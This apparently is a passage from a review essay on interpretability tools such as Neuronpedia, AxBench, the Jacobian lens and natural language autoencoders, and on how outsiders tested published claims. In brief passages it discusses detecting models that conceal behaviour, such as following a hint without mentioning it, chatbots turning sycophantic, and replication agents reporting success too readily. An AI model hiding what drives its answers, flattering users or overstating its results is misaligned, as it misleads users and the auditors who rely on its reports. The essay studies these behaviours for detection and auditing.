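Steering offers a way round the dependence on datasets. If adding a feature labelled "baseball" makes a model write about baseball, the label captures something about the feature's effect, whatever text the labelling model saw. *AxBench* (2025), the Stanford benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests this on a large scale. A language model rates each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

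score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for forcing baseball into a reply that no longer makes sense. SAE features did worse on this test than a set of simple baselines, and asking the model to include the concept worked much better than steering.

In their reply, Jørgensen and Hansen report much better results for SAEs, using the Gemma 2 9B model and Google DeepMind's SAEs. They say the two set-ups differ in at least four ways.

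| | AxBench | The 2026 reply |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Neuronpedia's automated labels | Tags that Stack Exchange users gave their own posts |
| Choice of features | Features with a Neuronpedia label | The best matches between a feature and a tag, at most 50 per forum |
| Steering strength | One value for all features | A separate value for each feature |
| Sparsity of the SAEs | Lower | Higher, with about 10 features active at a time |

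Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that activated often in posts with a given tag and rarely in other posts, and screened out those with little apparent effect on the output. For each remaining feature, they generated 20 replies at each of 20 strengths, then used some of the replies to choose a strength and the rest to score it. On several of the 11 forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting did better overall.

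Most of the gain seems to come from choosing and labelling features more carefully. When the pair tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, they got results close to the benchmark's original ones. The features their method selected steered better than random ones, even with the Neuronpedia labels. Sparsity and screening for effects on the output made little difference. The reply gives no separate figure for how much tuning the steering strength contributed.

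The reply answers a different question rather than overturning the original finding. AxBench measures what happens when someone trusts a feature's label, much as a visitor to Neuronpedia does. Jørgensen and Hansen show that good features exist and that a researcher with tagged data can find them. Their topics were also easier, since prompting did better on them too. A visitor who steers with a randomly chosen feature should still expect that, fairly often, it won't produce the effect its label suggests. The cause may be a poor label, a badly chosen strength or a feature with little effect.

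The rating model adds some noise. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that clearly matched the intended topic but scored zero on it. A trial with Danish students showed no clear bias, but it was too small to be conclusive.

Neurons may be an alternative to SAE features here too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons using their top activating passages, their automated descriptions and a readout of what they add to the output. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The result favours the kind of evidence that browsers display, though the output readout was an important addition. But a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, so the result does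 not show that a person reading the same pages would choose as well.

### People watching a model's activations

In October 2026 Neuronpedia announced the Drift Calibrator, a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab that it lists as interface research. This appears to be the display that Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested on 246 people in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. The display is for ordinary chatbot users and shows how strongly a Llama model's activations point towards six traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy.

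Each participant held two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot and rated its traits before and after each one. The first conversation had no display. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to no display, a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, or a chart that changed after every message. They compared each person's ratings with the trait scores calculated from the model's activations, on a scale from −1 to 1.

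Participants without a display were typically off by 0.6 to 0.7, and chatting with the model made their ratings less accurate by this measure. People with either chart did modestly better than the control group, by 0.36 standard deviations on the main measure. Those with the changing chart did better than those with the fixed one by 0.32, but this difference did not appear on the study's other measures. Only participants in the control group became more confident that they could predict the model.

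The study used the display's own scores as the "correct" answers, so it shows only that people who see the scores give ratings closer to them, not that they understand the chatbot better. One participant read the replies, ignored the chart and gave the chatbot the top rating for empathy, calling it "very kind and empathetic". The activation score for empathy averaged −0.38, so the study counted this rating as a very large error. If the replies really were kind, the participant was right about the behaviour that mattered and the chart was misleading.

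Karny and colleagues checked the scores beforehand using system prompts written to produce each trait at ten different levels, and the scores closely followed the intended levels. But messages designed to bring out sycophancy in the ordinary assistant raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for empathy. The sycophancy score may therefore be too insensitive to warn people when a chatbot starts to flatter them, which is one of the researchers' intended uses.

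*Neural Transparency*, an earlier Media Lab study, compared a fixed version of the chart with an ordinary chatbot interface in a trial of 80 people. Karny and colleagues cite it for the finding that people misjudge how strongly their own instructions activate a chatbot's traits. This study, too, tested a purpose-built chart rather than a page about a neuron or feature.

None of these experiments measures whether people who use Microscope or Neuronpedia reach more accurate conclusions about a model than people who do not. Testing this would require a model whose inner workings or hidden behaviour the organisers already knew. Shone and Dunlap used such models, which researchers had deliberately finetuned to have hidden behaviours, and found that comparing neurons before and after finetuning helped an auditor discover what had changed. A trial could use the same models and give some auditors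 a browser and others only the chat window.

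## Cases of outside checking and follow-up research

Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence is the record of how people have used the browsers. In the cases below, most people who tested a published claim worked directly with the model, using their own code, and used the website little or not at all.

### The Circuits work on InceptionV1

OpenAI offered the car detector 4c:447 as a claim to inspect on Microscope. It matches work from Circuits, a project to explain networks neuron by neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published a month before Microscope opened, described how InceptionV1 detects cars by combining wheels and windows. An online post recommending the paper praised its claims as specific, concrete and testable.

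Microscope's pictures could help a visitor judge whether the supposed wheel detector, 4b:373, responds to wheels. To check whether the car detector is built from that neuron, the visitor would need the connection weights between the two, and *Zoom In* linked to a separate "weight explorer" for those. No user of either site is known to have published a test of the car detector.

The article also made a far more influential claim, that the car feature appeared to spread into a group of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues explained this by superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons because the network has too few. Concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere, so later neurons could still recover "car" from the pattern across the dog neurons. This circuit and the cat-and-car neuron helped turn researchers from single neurons towards methods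 such as SAEs.

In October 2026 Cammarata rejected this reading. He now says that no later neuron reads the combination, so it did not encode a hidden car feature. A Chinese news report by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that, on the new reading, the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. This is true of many dog photographs and of a car seen from the front, so the neurons support both classifications. Under superposition, a later neuron would have to identify the car from the particular pattern across the group, whereas on the new reading the neurons pass on "seen from the front" to whatever can use it.

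Cammarata's team reached this conclusion by tracing gradients through the circuit and switching parts of it off, with help from AI agents. Visitors to Microscope cannot run such experiments on its prepared images, and the optimized images may have encouraged the mistake. InceptionV1's training data contains many more dogs than cars, and according to 高 the optimized images drifted towards dogs and stayed there. A visitor who opened the pages of the disputed neurons would probably have seen dogs and taken this as confirmation.

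The cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, has a similar history. Cammarata now describes it as a V-shape detector and says that fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round objects push its activation below zero. An earlier explainer by outsiders, *What are polysemantic neurons*, considers whether such a neuron might detect "sleekness", in which case snakes and ferrets should activate it too. It then reports that researchers had tried this kind of test and seen only cats and cars.

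Other outsiders studied related questions but did not re-examine the car circuit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers, found curve detectors that studies of single neurons had missed, and kept superposition as the explanation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post from April 2024, described three ways in which neurons could respond to unrelated things without superposition. In one of them, the network has room for all its concepts, but their directions don't line up with single neurons. The post's theoretical argument weakened the inference from polysemantic neurons to superposition. A commenter added that people may miss what a neuron's inputs have in common, which is roughly what Cammarata now says happened.

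The model was public for all six years, and the correction came from one of the people who had made the claim. Public access made an outside check possible but doesn't seem to have prompted one, unless someone tried and never published. The article showed only one circuit of this kind, a weakness readers could see without any tools, and Cammarata says he never saw another.

It is less certain that the correction is right. The best evidence for it may be an experiment in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If a shortage of neurons made networks combine unrelated concepts in single neurons, those ten should have been hard to interpret. Reportedly, all ten were readable and simply covered more, with one replacing ten curve detectors for different angles. But this layer handles simple shapes, which are easy to merge, so the test may be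 less severe than it sounds.

Cammarata's most striking figure, that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret, comes from a version of InceptionV1 with an improved architecture, so it doesn't settle what the original neurons do. He also thinks that polysemantic neurons generally grow from one meaning to related ones, as when a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". This account is hard to refute because someone determined to find a link between two inputs usually can. It needs to predict new inputs as well as explain old ones.

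The public response was mostly opinion. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. About six weeks after the essay, inneratom-ai published the measurements of 23 open models. They tested a claim about language models from the essay's companion paper, so the car circuit still has no known outside check. Cammarata has put the retrained InceptionV1 in a new public browser, where anyone can inspect the improved version.

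### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which maps a model's internal activations to the words that they make it more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For activations h at some layer, the lens calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = U · norm(Jh)

U is the model's output matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before U. J is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry gives how much a tiny change in one number of h changes one number in the model's final activations, at the same token or a later one, averaged over many prompts. If J leaves h unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens, an older method.

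Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the method, argue that the lens reveals a workspace where the model holds intermediate ideas. In a Neuronpedia demonstration, a Qwen model is asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. It answers correctly without any written reasoning, and the top word in the lens is "spiders", which does not appear in the question. In the week of the launch, Neuronpedia had fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B, and invited people to contribute more. Visitors can also swap one idea for another and watch the answer change, although in small models it is easy to make the swap too strong.

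Anthropic sent a draft of the paper to an outside researcher and asked for a public review. The reviewer's team fitted its own lens for Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 passages of 128 tokens, whereas Anthropic had averaged over about 1,000 prompts. The team found that a coding agent with a copy of the paper could fit the lens fairly well. It also reproduced several of the experiments, and the reviewer judged that the evidence for some kind of working memory was strong.

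The reviewer also considered simpler explanations. Anthropic interprets the model as completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" by first working out France and then Paris. Alternatively, the model might have a general direction for Frenchness and add "capital city" to it, with no intermediate step. In that case, swapping out France and swapping out Paris should change the answer about equally well. Anthropic found that swapping the intermediate idea worked significantly better in the middle layers, which counts against the alternative. But the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts that the reviewer examined in Qwen, so the alternative remains possible for those prompts.

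The reviewer was more sceptical about experiments in which Anthropic removed ideas from a model and then read what it wrote, because the removal might only stop the model from using certain words. Overall, the reviewer concluded that the J-lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them.

The reproduction also produced a new, preliminary finding. When Qwen processes an ambiguous sentence, such as a line that could be prose or the start of a song, the lens often shows Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Subtracting the directions for those tokens made Qwen worse at identifying the right interpretation. But steering can also impair a model more generally, and the team had not ruled out every other explanation.

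A commenter on the review had tested the lens that Neuronpedia released for Qwen2.5-7B. The test used a model that sometimes followed a hint in the question without mentioning it, and the commenter knew in which cases this had happened. Before running the test, the commenter registered the margin by which the lens would have to beat a baseline that used only word frequencies. On new examples, the lens scored 0.746 at detecting the hidden behaviour, and the baseline scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the registered margin, so the test does not establish that the lens adds anything to counting words in the transcript.

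As a control, the commenter ran the lens on the same questions without hints, using the labels from the hinted versions. The lens scored 0.591 (uncertainty range 0.532 to 0.659), and the commenter described this result as chance. If 0.5 means guessing, as it usually does for detectors, the whole range is slightly above chance, and the control is weaker than the commenter suggests. Still, this is the clearest case in which a browser's release helped an outsider test a method, because the commenter did not have to fit a lens first.

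In a separate test on GPT-2, a self-described beginner compared the J-lens with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium, and at the remaining layer it ranked the token only one place higher. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, where it should have had an advantage. Refitting the lens on five times as much text made little difference.

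The author wrote a version that would run on an Intel Mac, using Anthropic's code only as a reference and none of Neuronpedia's lenses. Two checks make a simple bug less likely. The output matched the logit lens exactly when J was set to leave h unchanged, and the calculated derivatives agreed with measured ones to within about one part in a million. But the result depended on how the author fitted the lens. Skipping the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens.

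This is reasonable evidence that the J-lens predicts upcoming words badly in two small models from 2019, on which the logit lens is unusually good. It has less bearing on Anthropic's main claim, because a lens could find "spiders" in the leg question and still predict the next word badly. Rerunning the comparison with Anthropic's code would show how much of the failure comes from the author's version.

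Researchers have begun to use the lens as a tool. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap relied on it to read what individual neurons add to a model's output. Their work doesn't independently check the lens, and any fault in the lens could carry over into their results.

### Natural language autoencoders

The J-lens can only identify ideas that correspond to a single token, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in whole paragraphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a collaboration with Anthropic that put NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia. In each NLA, one model, the activation verbalizer, turns activations into text, and a second, the activation reconstructor, estimates the activations from that text alone.

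If the recovered activations are close to the originals, the text must carry much of the same information. The text can still be false as a person would read it, and Lin and Chanin warn that NLAs can confabulate. They asked outsiders to develop reliable benchmarks that are hard to game. Without such benchmarks, visitors can't easily tell an accurate explanation from one that only sounds plausible.

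Researchers can query the NLAs through Neuronpedia's API. The default limit is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, for a maximum of 1,920 tokens an hour. That is enough to examine a few conversations, but a test on thousands of passages would be slow. Neuronpedia raises the limit for some researchers. Anthropic's training library is open source, so people with suitable hardware can also train their own NLAs.

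Andy Xu, a community contributor, trained a verbalizer for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's team tested it and found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts, but could not reproduce poetry planning, in which a model chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. The team published the failure and asked readers to report any success. The verbalizer may have missed the plan, or such a small model may not plan its rhymes. Someone could find out which by looking for the plan with another method.

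Lin and Chanin also tried giving the verbalizer the direction of an SAE feature instead of ordinary activations. The resulting text sometimes matched the feature's top activating examples, so they built three experimental scores for existing labels. One score, which turns the label into activations and compares them with the feature's direction, worked poorly. The other two compare the label with the verbalizer's text and worked somewhat better. Lin and Chanin said they had no idea why the method sometimes works and asked for a proper study.

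Agreement between such methods is some evidence that their results are correct, but perhaps weaker evidence than it appears. The J-lens reviewer expected NLAs and the J-lens to agree partly because both depend on how the model represents its vocabulary. If so, they could also make the same mistakes.

### Community projects and use counts

Other outsiders have built tools for repeating or extending research. In April 2026, Neuronpedia featured MechInterp-Replication, a tool by Zach Goldfine, who was then taking a course in interpretability. A user tells a coding agent which paper to repeat and on which model, and the software guides the work and helps vet the result. Goldfine first used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, with six open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Neuronpedia would like to see such replications compared with ones done by hand, which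 matters because an agent could make a mistake that causes a replication to fail, or could report success too readily.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* checked Anthropic's attribution graph method by applying it to a mechanism that researchers already understood. This makes a wrong graph much easier to recognize. Goodfire researchers also uploaded a graph of GPT-2 Small to Neuronpedia, which accepts graphs made with other software.

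Weightpedia, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, sets an even stricter standard. It studies single connection weights in OpenAI's Python model by setting one weight to zero at a time and measuring how much the model's predictions change. The goal is to write a short program that correctly predicts when each weight matters. Errors in such a program are easier to spot than errors in a label such as "snippets of code", which is vague enough to fit almost anything.

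Michael Kenney's Circuit-Motifs extends earlier work more than it checks it. The tool searches any attribution graph in Neuronpedia's format for small patterns of connections, using a method borrowed from systems biology. It does not check the graph itself, so an error there would affect the analysis too. Melissa Wessel's NP-Feature-Compare is simpler. It displays two features side by side, such as one from Gemma 3 4B before instruction training and one from after it.

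Neuronpedia's traffic suggests that many more people use the site than publish anything about it. In June 2025, Lin reported that users had generated almost 5,000 attribution graphs and that the site's API had received a record 100,000 calls in one day. Both figures predate the J-lens and NLAs, so current use may be quite different.

Neither number measures verification. A hundred thousand calls a day is little more than one per second, and a single script that downloads labels could account for most of them. Lin and Chanin have since asked people not to fetch features individually through the interface. Many of the graphs may come from students repeating the Dallas example or visitors trying a prompt out of curiosity. A useful check, meanwhile, might add almost nothing to the counts, since a researcher could open one page, see that a feature doesn't do what a draft paper says, and delete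 the sentence.

The published record probably also favours successes. People who fail to reproduce a result have to consider whether they made a mistake, and many presumably give up then. The person who ran the GPT-2 test did five further tests before publishing, which is more work than most people would do to defend a success. Neuronpedia's newsletters mostly feature new releases and promising projects, so an abandoned replication is unlikely to appear in them. Some failures become public, as the GPT-2 and poetry results did, but nobody knows how many others there were. Registering tests in advance, as the J-lens commenter did, would help if the registrations were public, because there would then be a record of abandoned tests.
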